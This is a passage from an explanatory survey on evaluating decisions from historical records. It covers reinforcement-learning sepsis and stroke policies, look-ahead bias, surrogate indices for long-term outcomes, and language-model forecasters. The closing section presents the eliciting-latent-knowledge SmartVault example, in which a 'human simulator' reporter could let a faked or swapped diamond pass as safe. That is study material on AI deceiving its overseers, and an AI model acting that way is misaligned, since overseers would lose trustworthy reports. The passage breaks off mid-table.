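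Estimates from old records need the three conditions for off-policy evaluation: well-defined actions, no unrecorded confounding, and coverage. They also depend on choices researchers make before the evaluation, such as what to reward and how to divide a patient's stay into steps. Several prominent results have proved sensitive to those choices.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are often uncertain. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of both.

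*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used training data from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour blocks and sorted every block into one of 750 states. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the data set with some changes and reported five dose levels for each of two treatments, for a total of 25 possible actions.

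The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if not. Using weighted importance sampling, Komorowski and colleagues estimated that more patients would survive under the learned policy than under their doctors' decisions. Members of the same team later put the policy's value at 99.5, against 0 for the doctors, as Festor, Jia and colleagues report in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). (These are units of reward, not percentages.)

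Across 2,000 resamplings of the patients, the 25th and 75th percentiles of the policy's estimated value were both 99.5. This narrow range shows only that the estimate depends little on which patients are in the file. If doctors chose treatments for reasons that nobody recorded, every resample contains the same distortion. Such a high and steady figure could also mean that nearly all the weight fell on survivors, if the team used the same method as in 2018.

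A rough calculation shows how few patient records can be used to test a policy like this. Luo and colleagues' version of the data covers up to 72 hours per patient, or 18 blocks. Suppose doctors choose the recommended pair of doses 80% of the time, which is a high estimate given 25 options. They then match the policy in all 18 blocks for 1.8% of patients (0.8 to the 18th power), or about 300 of the 17,083. If they agree with it half the time, they match it throughout for one patient in 262,144.

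In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues listed seven pitfalls in evaluating reinforcement learning in healthcare. According to Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, these include unsuitable methods of off-policy evaluation and too little analysis of confounding. Some of Festor and colleagues' results show why confounding is a concern. Patients had very low blood pressure at 29,089 decision points, and at 54% of these the doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid. The researchers class this as unsafe, but it was more common when patients were otherwise less ill. The researchers suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in these patients because they were doing relatively well. If some signs that patients were doing well were not recorded, a value model would overestimate how safe it is to withhold treatment.

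In the title of a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician really learns optimal treatment. Frost and colleagues cite the critique for the point that averaging over long blocks of time can hide dangerous episodes. For example, an hour at a mean arterial pressure of 50 followed by three hours at 80 averages 72.5, which looks harmless.

Luo and colleagues then ran more than 17,000 evaluations on the same sepsis task, varying the algorithm, the reward and the method of evaluation. In some combinations, a policy that picked doses at random scored higher than the trained policies. Random dosing would surely be dangerous, so in those cases either the training had failed badly or the evaluation couldn't detect a bad policy. Comparing a learned policy only with the doctors' decisions would not reveal either problem.

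### When doctors happened to agree with the rule

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a later study by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), addressed a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers trained a model to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin. They used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, training the model on 3,608 patients in California and doing most of the testing on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

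| In the 10,217 outside patients | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The main result was an odds ratio of 0.81 for death in hospital, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.91. This ratio compares hours in which doctors happened to do what the rule would have recommended with hours in which they didn't. All the patients received usual care, and doctors did not use the rule to treat any of them. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* nevertheless presented the result as a 19% reduction compared with usual care, and a 2025 review, *Transforming sepsis management*, called OVISS a prospective validation study.

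An hour also counts as a match if the doctor and the rule both wait. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors started it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. The rule recommended vasopressin for another 6,522 patients who never received it. Reading 0.81 as a forecast of what would happen if hospitals adopted the rule requires assuming that the recorded variables account for every important reason why care matched the rule in some hours and not others, and that the association would hold when doctors followed the rule for a patient's whole stay.

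The records left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues also mention that early vasopressin may reflect more vigilant care, which could save lives by itself. They measured how strong such a hidden influence would have to be with the *E-value*. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A hidden factor can explain away the whole association only if its risk ratios with both the treatment choice and the outcome can reach at least E. About four in ten patients died, and when deaths are this common, an odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio. The square root of the odds ratio is a standard approximation of the risk ratio, so 0.81 becomes 0.90. The inverse of 0.90 is 1.11, and the formula then gives 1.46, the value the study reports. For the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, which is 0.91, the same steps give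 1.27. A hidden difference in the quality of care could plausibly be that strong.

The result passed some checks. It was similar in all three outside databases, and matching the rule was not significantly associated with whether death fell in an odd- or even-numbered block of time, which it shouldn't affect. But the result was sensitive to modeling choices. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. The association was also no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour blocks or gave the parts of the reward equal weights.

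The choice of reward matters because vasopressin can reduce the need for norepinephrine, and the reward counted a lower norepinephrine dose as a success. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, give the weights as −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in the dose. Twenty hourly reductions would therefore cancel out a death, before discounting. A policy could earn a higher total reward in this way without saving anyone. (The study also estimated a gain for the mortality part alone, but by the same importance-sampling method.)

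Murray and colleagues also object to the simple rules the study used for comparison, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. Guidelines note that some doctors start at 0.25 to 0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer test. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the learned model adds anything to the advice "start earlier".

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs offer an outside check on OVISS. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. The approximate risk ratio of 0.90 from OVISS falls inside that interval, so the trials are consistent with it, but they are also consistent with no benefit. The trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS is about when to start it.

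### Prognosis inside the reward

Severity of illness can distort an estimate even when the records contain it, because the value model may adjust for it badly. Rhee's August 2026 preprint describes an apparent case in stroke care. It covers 44,894 patients in a South Korean registry and a choice among six drug combinations, made in the acute phase and again at discharge. The outcome is disability three months later on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead), and the main part of the reward is minus one-sixth of that score.

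Under fitted Q-evaluation, the learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point of disability equals about 0.167 on this scale, so even the larger advantage is about 0.06 of a point.

Rhee then trained another model to predict each patient's disability score Y from 743 baseline features x, leaving out treatment, and replaced the final reward with

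−(Y − f̂(x)) / 6

where f̂(x) is the prediction. A patient who did badly, but no worse than expected, no longer counts against the treatment. After a similar correction to the deterioration penalty, the advantage was +0.0025 (p = 0.291).

The earlier hospital with 100 severe and 100 mild patients shows what this subtraction does. A value model that ignored severity made treatment there look 15 points worse than no treatment. Suppose we first predict survival from severity alone, using the overall survival rates of 58% for severe patients and 91% for mild ones. Treated patients did 2.4 points better than those predictions on average, and untreated patients did 2.4 points worse, so treatment now appears to add 4.8 points to survival.

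That has the right sign but is smaller than the true 7.5 points. Most severe patients were treated, so the 58% already includes much of the treatment's benefit, and subtracting it removes part of the effect we want to measure. Rhee puts this loss at 24% to 27% in the stroke data. When only the final reward is corrected, allowing for this loss raises the estimate from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still very small.

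The bias makes treatment look harmful in the hospital, but it made the learned policy look good in the stroke study. A policy that favoured whatever patients with milder illness usually received would look better than it was.

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, but the name may overstate the reward's role. A patient's initial prognosis is the same whichever policy treats them, so subtracting it should change both policies' values equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. If the difference does change, the value model may not have fully adjusted for severity, so the subtraction is a useful test of the evaluation.

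The drop can't be attributed entirely to confounding, though, because the corrected reward also left out the original's extra terms for death and near-complete recovery, and a different reward can train a different policy. When Rhee corrected only the final reward and kept the original deterioration penalty, the advantage fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065. Correcting the penalty as well raised it to +0.0025. An estimate that varies this much is weak support for any claim about the policy, including the claim that it has no benefit.

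The result followed the same pattern when the outcome was disability after one year, falling from +0.0133 to −0.0004 among 35,744 patients. This is some reassurance, but the analysis used the same registry and the same kind of correction. The p-values come from 15 refits on overlapping groups of patients, which makes them look stronger than they are. Rhee, the only author, works for JLK Inc., a company in Seoul, and other researchers need approval to use the patient data.

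Rhee also compared fitted Q-evaluation with a quicker method that uses the estimates the training algorithm produced while learning the policy. Across about 450 training runs, these direct estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q-evaluation. Such ratios get very large when the smaller number is close to zero, and fitted Q-evaluation can also be wrong. Importance sampling could not settle the disagreement, because the weighted records carried only as much information as about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total.

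Rhee also reports an E-value of 18.37 for the apparent gain of +0.0101, and takes the later drop as evidence that E-values fail to detect this kind of confounding. The 18.37 isn't comparable with the 1.46 from OVISS, because Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error. With that method, a tiny gain can get a high E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

### Measurements on the wrong side of a decision

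Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data, usually produced by averaging or filling in readings to give time steps of equal length. Doctors don't act at regular intervals, so a single time step can contain a measurement, the decision it prompted and the effect of that decision.

Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 14 mmol/L at 1:50, which is too high. The doctor increases the insulin at 2:04, and by 3:30 the glucose is down to 9. A researcher then groups all the data from midnight to 4:00 into one block.

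If the state for that block is the average of its readings, it includes the 9 from 3:30. The doctor couldn't have known that number at 2:04, and the insulin helped to produce it. Tang, Yao and colleagues examined this problem, called *look-ahead bias*, in sepsis data in *Off by a beat* (npj Digital Medicine, May 2026). A model trained this way learns to judge a decision partly by its consequences, which haven't happened yet when a decision is made at the bedside. Luo and colleagues removed a similar leak when they rebuilt the AI Clinician's data. The description of the patient had included the fluid given in the current four hours, which was part of the action the model was supposed to choose.

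The recommended remedy is to describe the patient with readings from the block before the action. In the example, that block runs from 20:00 to midnight, when the glucose may have been normal. The remedy then creates a new fault. The doctor seems to have raised the insulin for no reason, and the reading of 14 moves into the next state, where it looks like a *result* of the extra insulin.

Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. More than 70% of the cases in which a doctor responded to an abnormal reading appeared in the wrong order, and the share rose with wider time blocks. The short response times may explain this. The median response to a high reading took 14 minutes. If the reading can come at any point in a one-hour block, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same block with probability 1 − 14/60, or 77%. With four-hour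 blocks, the probability is 94%.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers simulated 30 patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained program stood in for a competent but imperfect doctor and adjusted the insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained policies on the resulting records, both in their original form and converted to regular time steps, then tested every policy on virtual patients not used in training.

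Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, two methods designed to improve on recorded decisions, clearly beat the simulated doctor when trained on the original records. When the records were grouped into four-hour blocks, every policy did worse than the simulated doctor, and some did up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal this decline. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, but on the grouped data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times higher than the policies achieved.

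The evaluation failed because it used records with the same fault as the training data. Testing a model on held-out patients shows whether it has just memorised the others. But if the researcher has grouped the test patients' readings into the same time blocks, insulin seems to come before high glucose in their records too, and a policy that exploits this false pattern scores well. The test also misses look-ahead bias, because the test records give the model readings from after the decision, as the training records did. Researchers can detect the mistake only by running the policy on a real or simulated patient, or by going back to the original times.

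Shorter blocks may help. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared several lengths and got the best overall results with steps of one or two hours rather than the usual four. Frost and colleagues prefer to keep the real times of decisions. If the next decision comes after a time Δt, the training target becomes

r + γ^Δt V(s′)

where r is the discounted reward collected in the meantime. They also tried recording a decision every ten minutes, even when the simulated doctor had simply left the dose alone. Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate on these data, but the policies were weaker, perhaps because they learned to expect more chances to correct a dose than they would get.

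The size of these effects could differ in a real hospital. The simulator's intervals were random, while real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and its description of a patient was much simpler than an intensive-care record.

### Tests in patients

The three prospective human trials in Frost and colleagues' review concerned type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. The diabetes study was published as a proof of concept and the incontinence study as a pilot. No published randomised trial of the AI Clinician or the OVISS rule could be found as of early October 2026.

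The closest test under way is VASSPR, a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a design in which each hospital is assigned one of two strategies and later switches to the other. One strategy recommends adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommends waiting until it reaches 0.4. A copy of the registry entry, BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants and a July 2026 completion date for the main measurements. No results appear to have come out yet.

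If fewer patients die with the lower threshold, that will support the general advice from OVISS to start vasopressin earlier. It won't show that hospitals need a learned model, since a fixed threshold would have reduced deaths without one. If the thresholds lead to similar numbers of deaths, the OVISS rule might still help by choosing which patients get vasopressin and when. The rule recommended the drug for 87% of patients, so most of its benefit would have to come from choosing the right hour to start.

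## What supports predictions of outcomes that lie years ahead?

A trial can count deaths in hospital soon after treatment, but a school that wants to know how a course affects earnings at 40 usually has to decide whether to offer it long before the result arrives. A common solution is to use a *surrogate*, an early measurement that stands in for the later outcome, and to rely on old records for the link between the two.

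### The surrogate index

In 2019, Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many early measurements into a single prediction, the *surrogate index*. It needs two sets of records. The historical set H contains each person's background X, early measurements S and late outcome Y. The experimental set E contains X, S and the action A, but Y has not happened yet. The analyst fits a regression to the historical set,

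Ỹ = E_H[Y | S, X]

and uses it to fill in the missing outcome for everyone in the experiment. The estimated effect of the action is the difference in average Ỹ between the people who received it and the people who didn't.

Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, give the three assumptions behind this:

- *An unconfounded experiment.* Chance decides who receives the action, possibly with odds that depend on X, and everyone could have received either option.
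- *Surrogacy.* Among people in the experiment with the same S and X, the late outcome is independent of the action. The natural way for this to hold is that the action affects Y only through S.
- *Comparability.* The distribution of Y for a given S and X is the same in both sets of records.

In a simple randomised experiment, each assumption justifies one step:

E[Y(a)] = E_E[Y | A = a]

= E_E[ E_E[Y | S, X] | A = a ]

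= E_E[ Ỹ | A = a ]

The first line uses randomisation, the second surrogacy and the third comparability.

Suppose a newspaper's old records show that 80% of new subscribers who read it every week in their first month are still subscribers three years later, compared with 40% of those who don't. In an experiment, an email with reading suggestions raises the share of weekly readers from 50% to 60%. The index predicts that 64% of the emailed subscribers (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%) and 60% of the others will still be subscribers after three years. The newspaper can therefore estimate the email's three-year effect, a gain of 4 percentage points, after only one month.

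Now suppose the emails also annoy people, which lowers three-year retention by 6 points regardless of what they read. The emails then lower retention by 2 points overall, but the annoyance doesn't change the first-month reading figures. This is the *surrogate paradox*, in which an action improves an early measurement that is associated with good outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. The index could have accounted for annoyance if the newspaper had measured it, and catching such effects is the main reason to include many early measurements.

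A larger experiment would only make the wrong answer look more certain. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for the predicted gain is about 3.5 to 4.5 points. An interval based on actual retention would be about 2.4 times as wide, because whether people eventually stayed or left varies more than the 80% or 40% that the index uses in its place.

An index can be wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to the right choice. If annoyance reduced the gain by only 3 points, the true gain would be 1 point instead of the predicted 4, and sending the email would still be right. Yang and colleagues prove that an index leads to the best policy as long as it gets the *sign* of every difference between actions right for each type of person. This requirement is weaker than surrogacy and comparability together, but it is hard to know in advance whether it holds.

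### Checks against outcomes that later arrived

Yang and colleagues tested the method at *The Boston Globe*. In August 2018, the newspaper gave 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers a discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The recipients were chosen at random, with higher odds for people who seemed likely to cancel. The index used six months of revenue and the number of articles each person read in 20 sections of the website.

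A policy trained on predicted three-year revenue would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers. Its estimated gain was $40 per subscriber, with a 95% interval of $10 to $75. The researchers projected a total gain of $4–5 million over three years, including a second experiment. They based this projection on the index because they did not have three years of actual revenue.

They had 18 months of revenue data, so they repeated the analysis with 18-month revenue as the target. An index built from the first month alone gave a noticeably different estimate of the discount's effect than actual revenue did. This makes sense because the discount lasted eight weeks, so nobody had seen the price go back up by the end of the first month. With two months or more of early data, the index's estimates were statistically indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue.

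The policy trained on the six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than a policy trained on actual 18-month revenue, with an interval from $24 less to $5 more. That is a good result, but the loss could still be large enough to matter to a newspaper. The comparison is imprecise because the two policies made different choices for only 28% of subscribers. Policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving no discounts.

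*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Some of the support comes from Netflix, where researchers found that the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But matching decisions is easier than predicting the size of an effect, and two months is much shorter than three years. If the outcome is an average over the whole test, it also includes the two weeks of data used to predict it.

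The experts also listed cases where the early effect was misleading.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added badges | Daily users up 7% | Up 2.5% |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Above the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Activity up after a month | Down after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Above the control group after three months |

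Three of these four effects changed sign, and all three concern quality. Users seem to need time to notice that a service has become better or worse. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people first searched more to finish the same task and then gradually came back less often. The experts also said reversals are more common in pricing and in aggressive attempts to make money from games.

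It is hard to know how rare reversals are overall. The experts suspected that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make interesting stories. But companies tend to stop tests with very large early effects, good or bad, so nobody learns how those tests would have ended.

### When something else drives both the early sign and the outcome

The surrogate index can fail even when the action has no side effects. Suppose reading the newspaper doesn't affect whether people stay, but how much free time people have affects both.

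| Half of subscribers | Read weekly | Stay three years |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time | 90% | 85% |
| Busy | 10% | 35% |

Among weekly readers, 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% stay, and the same calculation gives 40% for the others. The old records are therefore unchanged, and the index still predicts a gain of 4 points from the email, although the true gain is zero. Surrogacy fails because the weekly readers in the emailed group include people the email persuaded to read weekly, who are more likely to be busy than the usual weekly reader.

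Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, say that this is very common on streaming services, where free time increases both viewing and retention. Their remedy is to learn the link from past randomised experiments instead of from ordinary records. They look for a function h that predicts the right average outcome in every group of every past experiment:

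E[Y − h(S) | A] = 0

In the free-time example, a past experiment raised weekly reading from 50% to 60%, and 60% of both groups stayed. The only values of h that fit are 60% for weekly readers and 60% for everyone else, so the predicted gain from more reading is correctly zero. If 64% of the emailed group had stayed, the same two equations would have given 80% and 40%. The approach works because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of busy and free people. In its simple form, it also requires that actions affect the outcome only through S, and that free time and reading have separate effects on retention that add together.

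Most changes to a website barely affect anyone, however, so differences between groups come mostly from chance, and the confounding returns. A group that happens to contain more people with free time will show both more reading and higher retention. A regression across many experiments that had no effect at all would recover the misleading 40-point link. Bibaut and colleagues avoid this by splitting each group in half at random, averaging the prediction error in each half and multiplying the two averages. The chance differences in one half are independent of those in the other, so they cancel out over many experiments.

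Many organisations have no such collection of experiments. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) instead uses two indirect measurements of the hidden factor, W and Z. W must neither affect nor be affected by the action or the early measurements. Z must have no link to the late outcome once we know the early measurements and the hidden factor.

Adjusting for W alone leaves some confounding because W is a noisy measurement. Z helps to show how noisy it is. Suppose that, among people with the same early earnings, a difference in Z goes with a difference of 0.1 in average W and $10 in average later earnings. Both differences come from the hidden factor, so the prediction should rise by $100 for each unit of W. More generally, the method looks for a function h that satisfies

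E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

and uses h in place of the ordinary index.

Hung and Chen used data from a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, to test whether they could estimate the programme's effect on fourth-year earnings from earnings and employment in the second and third years. They split the trial's participants at random, then hid fourth-year earnings in one half and the treatment in the other.

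| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result | $15.30 | 5.49 |
| Surrogate index | $7.05 | 3.70 |
| Surrogate index, adjusted for W and Z | $7.30 | 3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | 7.92 |

The new estimate is very close to the trial's, but its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32, so it can't rule out the ordinary index's $7.05. The choice of W, whether someone held a GED (a certificate equivalent to finishing high school), is also questionable. If employers prefer applicants with a GED, it raises early earnings directly, which the method does not allow. The random split also guaranteed comparable samples, so the test provides little evidence about how the method works on records from another time or place. The method also can't detect a direct effect like the annoying email's, because no one in the data has both a recorded treatment and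 a recorded late outcome.

### Using whole experiments as data points

A company with many finished experiments can predict late effects without explaining how they come about. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) treat each past experiment as one data point. The inputs are the effects measured on each early day, and the target is the effect measured on a late day. For a new experiment, they select the past experiments with the most similar early effects and fit a regression to those.

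If past emails that raised weekly reading by 10 points went on to lower retention by 2, this method would predict a loss of 2 for the next such email, even if nobody knew the emails were annoying. Instead of surrogacy, it assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. An email that annoys people in a new way would break that assumption.

The researchers used 196 experiments at DoorDash, a delivery company, and predicted the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19. They always trained on earlier experiments and tested on the next 50. Their typical error was lower than that of two methods that predict each group's late outcome and take the difference. They had only daily averages, not data on individual users, so they could not compare their method with the surrogate index. They found that the relationship between early and late effects differed from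 the relationship between early and late averages (p = 0.00002), which is evidence against applying a relationship learned from ordinary outcomes to effects.

DoorDash can finish several such experiments in a year because it has to wait only until day 55 for the outcome. For a ten-year outcome, every finished experiment began at least ten years ago, and any link between early and late measurements learned from historical records is at least that old too. Comparability then requires that subscribers, patients or workers today behave as they did a decade ago. Sigerson and colleagues report that even a link learned from older notification experiments can go out of date as notifications change.

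### Forecasters trained on events that have since resolved

Experiments on elections, court cases and mergers are rare. Some researchers have instead trained language models on thousands of varied questions whose answers have since become known, hoping the models will learn to forecast in general. Such a model predicts what *will* happen, not what an action would change.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting market, and later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model reads a question and some news headlines, then states a probability p. Its reward is −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The average of (p − y)² is the Brier score, and a lower score is better.

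In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used log loss with the sign reversed as the reward for a 32-billion-parameter model. Log loss and squared error both favour the true probability, but they penalise extreme mistakes differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the squared error is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the log loss is 6.9.

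Even a proper reward can produce poor forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model's two sampled forecasts are 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores better on average, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these two gaps the same size. The 100% forecast then has the higher average reward because it scores higher nine times out of ten, and the model learns to forecast 100%. In the 2025 experiments, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it.

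The table gives the main results on questions outside the training data. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| **1,265 Polymarket questions** | | |
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 14B model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| **293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site** | | |
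| 32B model before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| 32B model after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 |

Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the 32-billion-parameter model had almost no skill on this measure before training. The improvement is large, but some of it may come from learning how often such questions end in yes. If a quarter of them do, always answering 25% scores 0.1875. Neither study includes such a constant forecast among its baselines. The market was also clearly better than any model in the 2025 comparison.

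### Keeping the answer out of the question

Testing a forecasting model on past events is fair only if the model could not have gotten the answer from the news supplied with the question, its original training text, or its later training questions.

In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues gave the model only headlines dated before the forecast. News archives sometimes misdate articles, so they also had another language model, o3, look for articles that revealed later information, and they dropped the affected questions from the test. The model saw the training questions in date order and only once, because a second pass would have let it memorise the outcomes. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved.

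*Future-as-Label* uses only events that resolved after the model's original training text ends. A separate language model uses later news to determine what happened, without access to the forecasts. The training and test periods can still overlap slightly. Training forecasts run to January 30, 2025, and test forecasts start on February 1, but a training question could take several weeks to resolve, so its answer could contain news from after the first test forecasts.

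*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet. Each evening, the system selects about 500 questions from 72 websites, such as whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. A language model searches the web and forecasts the answers. The next evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. The researchers report that three models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. This method requires waiting for every answer, which here takes one day.

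### What happens to questions without an answer

All of these systems need a question's answer to calculate a reward, so unresolved questions drop out of training. This can bias the forecasts, because yes and no answers often take different amounts of time to arrive. For example, "Will the company announce a merger by the end of December?" can resolve as yes on any day until then, but usually resolves as no only when December ends.

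Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 questions like this, each with a 20% chance of yes. Half have passed their deadline, which gives 200 yes and 800 no. The others are halfway to their deadline. If the events are spread evenly over time, 100 of those have already resolved as yes, and the remaining 900 are still open. Of the 1,100 resolved questions, 300 are yes, or 27%. A model trained on them learns to predict 27% when the true chance is 20%.

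In general, dropping unresolved questions changes the odds of yes by a simple factor:

odds(yes | resolved) = odds(yes) × P(resolved | yes) / P(resolved | no)

In this example, 75% of the questions whose answer will be yes have already resolved, but only 50% of those whose answer will be no. The odds of yes are therefore 0.375 among resolved questions, compared with 0.25 among all questions. Bail records have a similar problem. A test set with the same bias would not reveal the error.

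Turtel and colleagues dealt with this in their 2025 test set by using only questions whose original deadline had passed when they collected the data. They did not apply the rule to the training set, so the model may have learned some of the bias even though the test was fair.

Deadlines don't remove every form of selection. *Future-as-Label* discards examples that its resolver can't settle with high confidence, and FutureWorld excludes questions whose source has not published a usable answer in time. If newspapers report that a merger happened but rarely report that one didn't, these exclusions could also leave too many yes answers. They also remove the questions whose outcomes are most open to dispute.

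### From weeks to years

The questions in *Future-as-Label* resolve within days to several weeks, and those in FutureWorld resolve the next day. Success on them is therefore only indirect evidence about forecasts for 2036. Some of what a model learns should carry over, such as not saying 100% too readily and considering how often similar things have happened. Other skills may not carry over, because a model can do well on next-week questions by learning that most things stay as they are, which is a much worse rule over ten years.

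Leakage limits direct training on long-range forecasts. If a model's original training text ends in January 2025, that text covers much of what happened before then, so in October 2026 the longest forecast the model can be trained on without leakage spans 21 months. A developer could train a new model only on text from before 2016 and have it forecast the following decade, but it would have less text to learn from.

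Dropping unresolved questions also does more damage when the questions cover longer periods. If a researcher collects ten-year questions now and trains a model on them after one year, only those settled early will have answers. For questions of the form "Will this happen by 2036?", nearly all of those answers will be yes.

Long-range outcomes also tend to depend on the same few events, such as a war or a deep recession, so a thousand questions may contain much less evidence than a thousand. If every pair among n outcomes has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

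n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With a thousand questions and a correlation of just 0.05, that is about 20. Next-day questions have the same problem on any one day, but a new set arrives every evening. A new decade takes ten years.

A developer who can't wait ten years for an outcome could use bootstrapping, which trains today's forecast towards the one the model makes next year, though that later forecast would still be a prediction about the remaining nine years. The developer could also train on milestones that resolve sooner, such as whether a new drug passes its first trial. These milestones would be surrogates for the ten-year outcome, so the developer would need a reason to believe that they capture everything about the present choice that will matter in ten years.

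## Does accuracy on checkable cases carry over to cases nobody can judge?

A developer can check a ten-year forecast after ten years and find out whether the early milestones were good surrogates. Waiting doesn't help with outcomes that nobody can judge. For these, developers usually train a value model on cases that people can judge and hope that its accuracy carries over to the rest. There is an argument that even high accuracy on the checked cases doesn't guarantee this, but there is also a fair amount of experimental evidence that accuracy often does carry over.

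### Two rules that fit the same labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the argument using the example of the SmartVault, a building whose many sensors and moving parts protect a diamond. A *predictor* predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, a value model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the action sequence with the best predicted rating.

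Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Such a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly get that footage right unless its calculations represented the swap or the picture somewhere. So Christiano and colleagues consider training a *reporter*, an extra output that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but they have no reliable answers for the complicated scenes, where they need the reporter most.

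At least two rules would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. The two rules agree whenever the person's conclusion is right.

Suppose a developer trains a value model on 1,000 scenes in which the sensors are accurate and people always judge correctly whether a diamond is safe. In 1% of the next 10,000 scenes, a false sensor reading makes a missing diamond look safe.

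| | 1,000 training scenes | 9,900 later scenes, honest sensor | 100 later scenes, fooled sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
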